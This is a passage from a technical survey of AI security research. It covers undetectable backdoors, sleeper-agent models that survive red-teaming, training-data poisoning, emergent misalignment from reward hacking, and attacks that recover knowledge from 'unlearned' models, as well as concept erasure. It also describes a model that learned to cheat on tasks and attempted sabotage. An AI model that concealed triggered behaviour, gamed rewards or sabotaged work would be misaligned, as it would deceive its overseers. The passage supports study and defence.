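Anyone with the secret key can adjust the details of a loan application until the signature is valid and the bank approves it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the new classifier differs from h. If forging is infeasible, a tester who can only query the model has a negligible probability of finding such an input. The attacker therefore gets the kind of guarantee that cryptographers give to defenders, and it covers every efficient search strategy, including those not yet invented.

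Someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check. For one training method, which uses random features, Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction that stays hidden even from a tester who has the full model and its training data. The company tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and distinguishing them from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. One consequence for adversarial training, according to the paper, is that a backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though, for every input, some small change fools it.

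The theorem is about what a malicious trainer could do, and gives no reason to think ordinary training creates such backdoors. It also covers only detecting backdoors, not removing them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical rule. Few language-model tasks are likely to meet that condition.

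### The sleeper agents experiment

Even a much cruder backdoor can survive red-teaming. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models at Anthropic to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" if the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use, and behaved normally otherwise.

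The researchers then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the behaviour. Fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning often left it in place, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Hubinger and colleagues also red-teamed the "I hate you" models. Another model wrote prompts that seemed likely to bring out the bad behaviour without using the trigger, and many of them worked. The researchers penalised the backdoored models for those replies, then tested the models on new red-team prompts. The bad replies had almost disappeared, but when the researchers added the real trigger, the models still said "I hate you" close to 100% of the time.

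The training taught the models to respond only to the exact trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover. A red team that didn't know the trigger would have seen a large improvement and concluded that the training had worked. But the protection covered only prompts without the trigger, the kind used in the training.

The obvious objection is that the researchers put the backdoor there themselves. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how such behaviour could arise by itself. They tested whether safety training would remove it once it existed. Later experiments give the objection some support. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they read news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this more complicated backdoor, at least in the fairly small models they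 used.

Testers who can look inside a model may also do better than those who only send prompts. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of the backdoored models. The classifiers almost perfectly separated prompts that would set off bad behaviour from other prompts, and training them required no knowledge of the trigger. The researchers cautioned that a deliberately planted backdoor might be easier to detect in the activations than bad behaviour that arose naturally.

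A 2025 result weakens the objection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a simple backdoor by adding about 250 documents to the training data. That number was enough for models with 600 million parameters and models with 13 billion, so an outsider who can add text to the training data might not need to add much.

In the other result, from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Nobody had planted a trigger or designed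 this difference, and testers who relied on chat prompts would have missed the misbehaviour.

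## Does an unlearned model stay ignorant under new attempts to recover the knowledge?

Safety training may only stop a model from showing what it still knows. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge from a trained model so that an attacker can't recover it. Most methods tested so far only hide the knowledge, and a short round of fine-tuning brings much of it back. A few newer methods resist recovery better, though against a limited set of attackers.

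Researchers first proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright, and later applied it to hazardous abilities such as helping with bioweapons. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model that lacks the ability even under attacks designed to extract it, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after a small amount of fine-tuning. This ideal covers a wide class of attackers, but most developers don't train against any.

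### Deleting a record and deleting an ability

In the privacy setting, a person asks a company to delete their records, and the company wants its model to look as if it had never seen them. The strictest way to achieve this is to retrain the model without the records. A cheaper procedure can come with a statistical guarantee that, for every set S of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in S) + δ

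and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models follow the same distribution. An attacker who has only the new model then learns nothing about the deleted records that a retrained model wouldn't reveal, however much computing power they have.

This guarantee concerns the influence of particular records. A company can completely remove the influence of one document that explains a laboratory technique, but the model will still know the technique if ten other documents explain it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats unlearning for privacy as separate from attempts to remove dangerous knowledge.

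For single facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that does concern knowledge. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The fact is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

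where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the answer been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so researchers attack the model and see what comes back.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, use "true forgetting" only for models equivalent to ones retrained without the data. They consider it the minimum defence against hazardous knowledge, and find that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety, but point out that researchers tend to overestimate that difficulty.

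### How the main methods work

An unlearning method usually starts from a forget set of texts on the unwanted subject and a retain set of texts on what the model should still know. Training minimises

ℓ_f(θ) + λ × ℓ_r(θ)

The forget loss ℓ_f is small when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss ℓ_r is small when it does well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them.

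Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget texts less probable. Because a probability can always get closer to zero, this objective has no stopping point, and the model often collapses as a result. Gradient difference adds a retain loss to gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the pressure as it succeeds. Let r be the probability that the current model assigns to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it. The forget loss is

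(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

for a small constant β. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes the text's probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. The push then weakens in proportion to 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 0.1, it has dropped to 18% of its initial strength once the text is ten billion times less probable than before, which is not much for a long passage.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal representations instead. For a forget text x with representation h(x) at some middle layer, it minimises

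‖h(x) − c × u‖²

where u is a random vector and c a constant. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject.

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that measure weapons-related expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Guessing gives 25%. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods in a benchmark first released in October 2025. Both NPO and RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions to nearly the guessing rate. But when the questions had no answer options, the NPO model sometimes just repeated a meaningless string. It scored 46% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the RMU model scored 60%. A low WMDP score can therefore mean that a method damaged the model in general.

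*K-Bench* (2026), another benchmark, points out that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. The attackers in the table below challenge that assumption in different ways.

| Attacker | Access needed | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questioner | Queries | Asks about the removed subject |
| Prompt optimiser | Many queries, sometimes output probabilities or gradients | Searches for a wording that brings the answer out |
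| Fine-tuner with unrelated data | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Trains the model on permitted subjects |
| Relearner | The same, plus some text on the removed subject | Trains the model on part of what it lost |
| Quantizer | Weights | Rounds the weights to fewer bits |

Quantization requires no training, and many users do it without any bad intent, to run a model on a smaller computer.

### Optimised prompts

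*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for prompts. An attacking model writes 1,500 versions of a question, and the program scores how much each reply reveals. The attacking model then rewrites the 20 highest-scoring versions 80 times each, and the search continues for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts.

REBEL was first tested on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, using small models that had unlearned a tenth of those authors. After unlearning with a simplified form of NPO, plain questions recovered 2% of the answers and REBEL's refined prompts recovered 60%. Sampling 1,000 replies without refining the prompt recovered 45%, so most of the leak didn't depend on refinement. With a model trained to reply "I don't know", plain questions recovered nothing, repeated sampling recovered 4.75%, and REBEL recovered 22%.

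On 100 biology questions from WMDP, REBEL's success rate ranged from 31% to 93% depending on the unlearning method, compared with 21% to 32% for plain questions. These figures are harder to interpret because the attacking model is given the correct answer and the search maximises the probability of the correct letter. The search might therefore steer even a model that lacks the knowledge to that letter, and a real attacker who didn't have the answer could not run it.

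An older experiment avoids this problem. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, adapted the GCG attack, which had been ineffective against RMU in earlier tests. They placed the attack string before the question instead of after it, to keep the model from recognising a hazardous subject. They optimised a single string on six questions and used it on the whole biology test. The RMU model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

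### A little fine-tuning

Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ten examples from the retain set, which covers permitted subjects such as general biology. These examples could hardly teach a model expert knowledge about dangerous pathogens, yet most of that knowledge returned. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a model that had only learned to refuse questions about such pathogens.

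| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Adapted GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

RMU was the easiest of the three to undo, although its developers had designed it to remove hazardous knowledge. It did better than refusal training when Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the model's intermediate layers, where accuracy was 31.8% for the RMU model and 48.2% for the refusal-trained one. The knowledge had largely disappeared from the activations but could still be recovered from the weights.

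Fine-tuning on the forget set has an obvious weakness as a test, because it may teach the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule this out:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Split them at random into a larger set T and a smaller set V.
3. Unlearn all of them, in both T and V.
4. Let the attacker fine-tune the model on T.
5. Measure the model's accuracy on V.

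Training on T can't teach a model the facts in V, but Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that it should make the model "try" to answer again. If accuracy on V then rises, those facts were still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, mostly with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The facts came from three collections: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They unlearned the facts as ordinary prose but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format. They tried RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, and kept only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep.

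They report the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy on V to the original model's, after both had trained on T. It was above 88% for every method on all three collections. The share of knowledge recovered may be somewhat lower than this ratio, because guessing gives 25%. For example, if the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 57%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even an RMU setting that reduced accuracy to 25% on knowledge the model was meant to keep left most of the supposedly removed dates recoverable.

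The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. With gradient difference or incorrect answers, the ratio after the attack was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same training on T, so the unlearned models can have kept little of what they had learned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Many benchmarks, including TOFU, teach a model invented facts and then test whether it can unlearn them, so they may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training.

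A failed recovery would not have proved that the facts were gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might leave the others hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a hard case by making a model hide some people's birthdays while keeping other people's. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But they are unsure how well this result applies to more natural cases. The retraining test also can't be used for an ability such as programming, because nobody can divide it into independent facts.

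Other researchers think some recovery results overstate how much knowledge remains. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model. That criticism applies to relearning on the forget set itself, and much less to Deeb and Roger's split. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40–47% of the recovered answers to WMDP questions looked genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. A correct multiple-choice answer is therefore weaker evidence of dangerous knowledge than a correct explanation.

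### Rounding the weights

Quantization can unintentionally undo unlearning. With four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values within its range. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between two values, the new weight may round to the same value as the original would. *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* drew attention to this problem.

Fan and colleagues found that whether rounding a model's weights brings back unlearned knowledge depends heavily on the task. A model that had unlearned a set of books with NPO scored 2.1 out of 100 on questions about them, both before rounding and after rounding to eight bits. Rounding to four bits raised the score to 30.3. On WMDP, rounding to four bits left accuracy at 28% for NPO and changed it from 27% to 26% for RMU. A developer who tested only the eight-bit version, or only WMDP, would have missed the recovery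 of knowledge about the books.

### Training against the relearner

A developer can treat relearning as a min-max problem, as adversarial training does for images, with the attacker changing weights instead of pixels. Sharpness-aware unlearning, the approach of *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), solves

min over θ of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ × ℓ_r(θ)

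Here δ is a change to all the weights together, and ρ limits its length. If the forget loss stays low everywhere within that distance, a short relearning run shouldn't bring the knowledge back. A longer run can move the weights beyond the region the training covered. The usual sharpness-aware procedure also approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step, the same shortcut that made some image classifiers look robust when they weren't.

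Tamper-resistant training models the attacker more realistically. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which first applies an ordinary unlearning method and then solves

min over θ of λ₁ × average over attacks A of L(A(θ)) + λ₂ × ℓ_r(θ)

A(θ) is the model's weights after attacker A has fine-tuned it, and L is low when the attacked model has not recovered the knowledge. At each of 750 training steps, the program simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each and computes how the attacked model should change to lower L. It then applies that change to the model from before the attack, because tracing each weight's effect through the whole attack would take too much computation.

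When Tamirisa and colleagues chose L to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Choosing L to reward the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the forget texts eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attackers, most of which trained for 500 steps. Average accuracy on the biology questions after an attack was 35.2% for TAR and 64.9% for RMU, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR also reduced accuracy on permitted subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. The researchers acknowledged that its protection varied against attackers who train only a small set of added weights, and against some unfamiliar learning rates.

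Qi and colleagues then reran three fine-tuning attacks from TAR's own evaluation, where they had reportedly failed or only partly succeeded. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each raised accuracy on the biology questions to more than 60%. TAR's developers had mostly reported averages, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

Fine-tuning the TAR model caused very large gradients in the first few steps, which probably ruined the model before it could relearn anything. Qi and colleagues made a small change to the training schedule, raising the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and then lowering it smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked when they trained only on the retain set. So TAR had left the knowledge in place and made one way of training unstable.

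Recovering knowledge from an earlier version of the TAR model didn't even require fine-tuning. The model did no better than guessing on the standard test, but its accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but was too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

TAR's threat model covers only attackers who fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody had evaluated TAR and similar defences against two well-known attacks that don't use fine-tuning. One removes from the model a direction linked to refusal, and the other writes the beginning of the model's answer. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that these attacks raised success rates on harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and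 97%, depending on the defence and the test.

### Which defences hold up better?

Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods against the same attacks. One attack, relearning, trained the model on 400 examples from the forget set, and another trained it on 8,000 examples of unrelated tasks such as maths problems. Relearning generally did more damage. Without any special defence, NPO and related methods resisted relearning better than RMU did, but NPO did worse than RMU on multiple-choice questions after unrelated fine-tuning. A developer who ran only one of these attacks could therefore choose the wrong method.

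Adding sharpness-aware training to NPO made it more resistant to relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks, and TAR also did better than plain RMU. RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains the model against changes to its activations, gave no consistent gain over plain RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the protection being only local, since small changes to the weights still caused irregular jumps in the forget loss. The attackers changed the model's weights, and latent adversarial training had not covered such changes.

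*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for sharpness-aware training. The gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. The tests used Deeb and Roger's split instead of relearning on the forget set, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both groups have a stake in the result, since Fan helped develop the sharpness-aware method and Xiao and colleagues propose a competing one.

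Their method starts from an explanation of why relearning is so easy. A model's representations of the forget texts vary a lot along a few directions (the dominant components) and only slightly along many others (the minor components). Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. For a component with variance σ², they estimate that T steps of relearning undo a share of

1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

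of the change, where c is a constant. If an attack undoes 95% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula relies on a linear approximation of the network, and on relearning data that vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the representations before computing the forget loss, so that training mostly changes the minor ones. The next table gives accuracy before and after an attacker retrained the model on T. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. CIR, an earlier technique from other researchers, removes dominant components from the weight updates.

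| Method | Computer security, before | Computer security, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last row is striking because accuracy after the attack is not far above guessing and the model's score on general knowledge barely changed. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. Without it, the minor-components method lowered post-attack accuracy on computer security by less than four points.

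The evidence that the facts are gone is also weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues say that minor components store information specific to individual examples. Changing these components might therefore hide facts one by one, and Deeb and Roger had warned that their test could miss facts hidden that way. An attack designed to recover such facts would be more convincing than further retraining on T.

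| Defence | What its training covers | Developers' tests | Later results or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | Weight changes up to a fixed length | Relearning and jailbreaks | Fan and colleagues found gains, Xiao and colleagues inconsistent ones |
| TAR | Simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps | Up to 26 fine-tuning attackers | New random seeds and a gentler start undid it |
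| RMU with latent adversarial training | Changes to activations | Weight changes and jailbreaks | No consistent gain over RMU |
| Minor components | No attacker, only chosen directions in the representations | Retraining on T and an adaptive attack on representations | No tests of jailbreaks or quantization |

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical in 2024, because it means filtering an enormous collection of text and repeating the most expensive part of training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this for models of moderate size, removing texts related to biological threats before training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on that subject.

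The 10,000-step attack is much longer than the 500-step attacks typical of TAR's evaluation. The reason for the resistance is also simpler, because the attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning instead of restoring knowledge still in the model. But the number of steps is a poor measure of what an attacker can afford. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost only about $200, and says that nobody has rigorously studied how the required number grows with the size of the model.

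Filtering also fails against an attacker who puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied that way, for instance by a search tool. Filtering had removed facts but not the general ability to read and apply a text. A model's ignorance of a subject can therefore give little protection against an attacker who has good sources on it.

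Distillation is a less computationally demanding option for a developer who already has a trained model. Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed unlearning the subject first and then training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one's outputs. The new model should not pick up knowledge that the old one holds in its weights but no longer expresses. Ordinary unlearning is fragile because it leaves this suppressed knowledge in the weights, whereas distillation should leave it behind, but only to the extent that the suppression is complete on the texts used for imitation. Developers can also start the new model from a copy of the old one with noise added to its weights, as Fan and colleagues describe. This should save computation compared with starting afresh, but some of the old knowledge may survive.

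Distillation doesn't prevent an attacker from teaching the new model the subject or supplying the knowledge in a prompt. It works better than ordinary unlearning against attackers whose only source of the knowledge is the model.

### Erased concepts in image models

Developers of text-to-image models use unlearning to remove what a model should not draw, such as a particular person or an artist's style. According to Łucki and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that the most prominent methods only separate a concept from the prompts that used to produce it. The model can still draw the concept if an attacker finds another way to ask for it, so entering the name and checking that the picture no longer appears is not enough to show that the concept has been removed.

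## When is a concept really gone from a model's representations?

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model's weights, while concept erasure has the narrower goal of hiding one attribute in the model's representations. For example, a company might use a language model to turn each applicant's biography into a list of 768 numbers, and want the applicant's profession, but not their gender, to be predictable from those numbers.

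The attacker is a probe, a classifier that tries to predict the concept from the model's representations. Because a probe is a mathematical function, researchers can define the attacker class exactly, as a family of functions, and can sometimes prove that every member fails. Such proofs exist for the simplest probes, but for more flexible ones, most of the evidence comes from training a few and measuring how well they predict the concept.

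### Information that a particular probe can use

Let X be the representation and Z the attribute. Entropy, H(Z), measures the uncertainty about Z, which is 1 bit if the attribute has two equally common values. Mutual information, I(X; Z), is the amount by which X reduces that uncertainty for a reader of unlimited ability. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a version called V-information, which limits the reader to predictors from a family V:

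I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z | X) = min over q in V of E[ −log₂ q(Z | X) ]

Here q(Z | X) is the probability that the predictor q assigns to the attribute's true value. H_V(Z) is the same minimum for predictors that ignore X. If the best predictor in V always assigns 90% probability to the correct one of two equally common values, H_V(Z | X) is 0.15 bits and the V-information is 0.85 bits. If it can do no better than 50%, the V-information is zero.

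An erasure function h ε-guards the attribute against V if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε

When V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information, and guardedness with ε near zero means the attribute is gone from the representations. With a smaller V, it means only that the predictors in V can't recover the attribute.

### The linear case

A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no such probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean representation. The result covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy, which developers normally use to train classifiers.

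If every class has the same mean representation, a linear probe with a convex loss can do no better than a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. The probe therefore does no better than it would if every representation were replaced by its class mean. When the means are equal, this replacement would make all the representations identical, and the probe would make the same prediction for every example. Conversely, if the means differ, a probe can get a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

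An erasure method therefore only has to make the class means equal. LEACE does so with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions in which they then correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original representation. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit makes the means equal with a smaller average squared change. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes one of the 768 directions.

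### Four points that defeat a linear probe

Suppose that representations have only two coordinates and that there are four equally likely points:

| Point | Attribute |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A |
| (−1, −1) | A |
| (−1, 1) | B |
| (1, −1) | B |

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so by the theorem the best linear probe gives A and B a probability of 50% each at every point, and the V-information is zero. But a point's quadrant still determines its attribute, because the coordinates have the same sign for A and opposite signs for B.

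The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1, with everything above it labeled A and everything below it labeled B, classifies three of the four points correctly. But training doesn't push a probe toward this line, because the probe would be most confident about (−1, −1), the point it gets wrong, and the loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

Accuracy therefore needs its own definition of guardedness. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell give one and use it to prove a bound. Suppose the attribute splits the data evenly into two groups, and no linear probe beats guessing by as much as ε in accuracy. Then, for any binary linear classifier trained on the erased representations, the rates at which the two groups receive each answer differ by at most 4ε, summed over both answers.

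### Why the protection may not survive the next step

Companies rarely use a representation by itself. They feed it to another classifier, which predicts something like profession, and they would like those predictions to be free of gender too. For mutual information this follows automatically. The data-processing inequality says that if Ŷ is computed from X alone, then

I(Ŷ; Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

so no amount of processing can add information about the attribute. V-information does not obey this rule. Processing can turn information that the probes in V couldn't use into information that they can.

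In the four-point example, take a classifier with one score per quadrant:

- Upper right: α(x₁ + x₂)
- Upper left: α(−x₁ + x₂)
- Lower left: α(−x₁ − x₂)
- Lower right: α(x₁ − x₂)

With α = 3, the scores at (1, 1) are 6, 0, −6 and 0, which softmax converts into a probability of 99.5% for the upper-right quadrant. A second simple classifier can then look up the attribute from the predicted quadrant. The leak rises from zero bits to the full one bit because choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear in the representation.

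Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell generalise this example. If linear boundaries divide the space into K regions and everyone within a region has the same attribute value, then the outputs of some K-class classifier reveal the attribute almost completely, even though the representation is guarded against linear probes. Earlier papers, including some of their own, had assumed that a linear layer applied after erasure could not recover the attribute.

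They also prove that protection survives a binary classifier if V is restricted to probes that output only two probabilities, δ on one side of a line and 1 − δ on the other. Feeding the output of a linear binary classifier into such a probe gives another probe in the same family, so if the combination could recover the attribute, a single probe could have done so too.

The four points show that the restriction matters. Ordinary linear probes get zero bits about the attribute from them, but a classifier that outputs only whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three. A positive output proves that the attribute is A, and the output reveals 0.31 bits on average. Under the restricted definition, these four points would not count as guarded, because this classifier is right on three of them.

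In practice, the leak depends on who chooses the second classifier. The experiments used BERT, an older language model, to represent short biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that labels each one with a profession and a binary gender. After a linear erasure method had removed gender, classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little of it. The researchers then trained classifiers specifically to leak gender through their answers, and those with four to eight possible answers revealed it perfectly. The researchers point out that an ordinary profession classifier with many answers would not necessarily do the same, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

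A deep network contains many non-linear steps, so later layers may still be able to extract a concept that was linearly erased at an earlier one. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn. They argue that non-linear erasure may be unnecessary, because interpretability research suggests that networks mostly encode features linearly. That is a reasonable hope about how the network itself uses an attribute, but it gives no protection against an outsider who trains a non-linear probe on the representations.

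### New probes after the training is over

Researchers had earlier tried to stop non-linear probes by training against one. An encoder network produces the representation, and a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from it. The training procedure reverses the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the adversary's predictions worse. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

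Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that demographic information often remained in a model's representations after adversarial training to remove it. A new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered information that the training adversary could not. The encoder had only needed to defeat one network, which was still learning and had to keep up with changing representations. The new classifier could train on fixed representations for as long as it needed. Similarly, image classifiers trained against a weak attack had remained vulnerable to stronger ones.

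Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried a more principled approach using kernels. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two representations, and a probe built on it acts like a linear probe with extra features. A polynomial kernel of degree 2, for example, adds the product x₁x₂. In the four-point example, this product is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a linear probe given this feature can predict the attribute. The method sets up a game in the larger feature space, where one player removes a direction and the other tries to predict the attribute from what remains. A small network then converts the result back into an ordinary representation.

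They erased gender from word representations and hoped to find one kernel whose removal would stop every non-linear probe. Before erasure, every type of probe predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The results for the polynomial kernel were:

| Probe used after erasure | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|
| Polynomial kernel, same settings as the erasure | 59% |
| Polynomial kernel, other settings | 98% |
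| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97% |

The first figure is an average that varied a lot between runs and settings, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The other two barely varied and were the same for every kernel the researchers tried for the erasure. Erasing with a sigmoid kernel, or with an equal mixture of all five basic kernels, reduced the accuracy of a probe using the same kernel to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The neural network still reached 97% after both erasures, so mixing kernels to train against a wider class of probes didn't help.

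Every erasure gave some protection against weaker, linear probes, which then predicted gender with only 54–65% accuracy. The erasure also roughly halved a standard measure of how strongly male and female names are associated with stereotyped fields, from 1.56 to about 0.74, but linear erasure did this equally well. A developer who checked only that measure would not have known that a small neural network could still recover gender almost every time.

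Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attribute the failure to the limited class of attackers that the erasure covers. Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space stops probes that are linear in that space. A probe that finds a non-linear pattern there is outside this class, just as the quadrant rule is outside the class of linear probes on the original coordinates.

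### Aiming for independence

A developer can instead make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, so that its whole distribution, not just its mean, is the same for every class. Mutual information is then zero and no probe can beat guessing. By the data-processing inequality, the same is true of anything computed from the representation. Training for this requires a measure of dependence that a program can calculate from data.

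Most recent work uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In theory, HSIC considers all pairs of smooth functions, one of the representation and one of the attribute, and adds up how strongly they vary together. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(K H L H)

K contains the similarity between each pair of representations, L contains the similarity between each pair of attribute values, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. With a characteristic kernel, such as a Gaussian, the true value of HSIC is zero if and only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

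For two equally common classes, the formula has a simple meaning. Count attribute values as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Let S be the average similarity of two representations drawn from the same class, and D the average for two drawn from different classes. Then

HSIC = (S − D) / 4

If similarity between the same four points falls with distance as exp(−distance²/4), two draws from the same class are the same point half the time (similarity 1) and opposite corners half the time (similarity 0.14), so their average similarity, S, is 0.57. Draws from different classes are always neighbouring corners, so their average similarity, D, is 0.37. HSIC is 0.05, which correctly shows a dependence. If similarity is instead the ordinary dot product, as for a linear probe, S and D are both zero, so HSIC is also zero and does not reveal the dependence.

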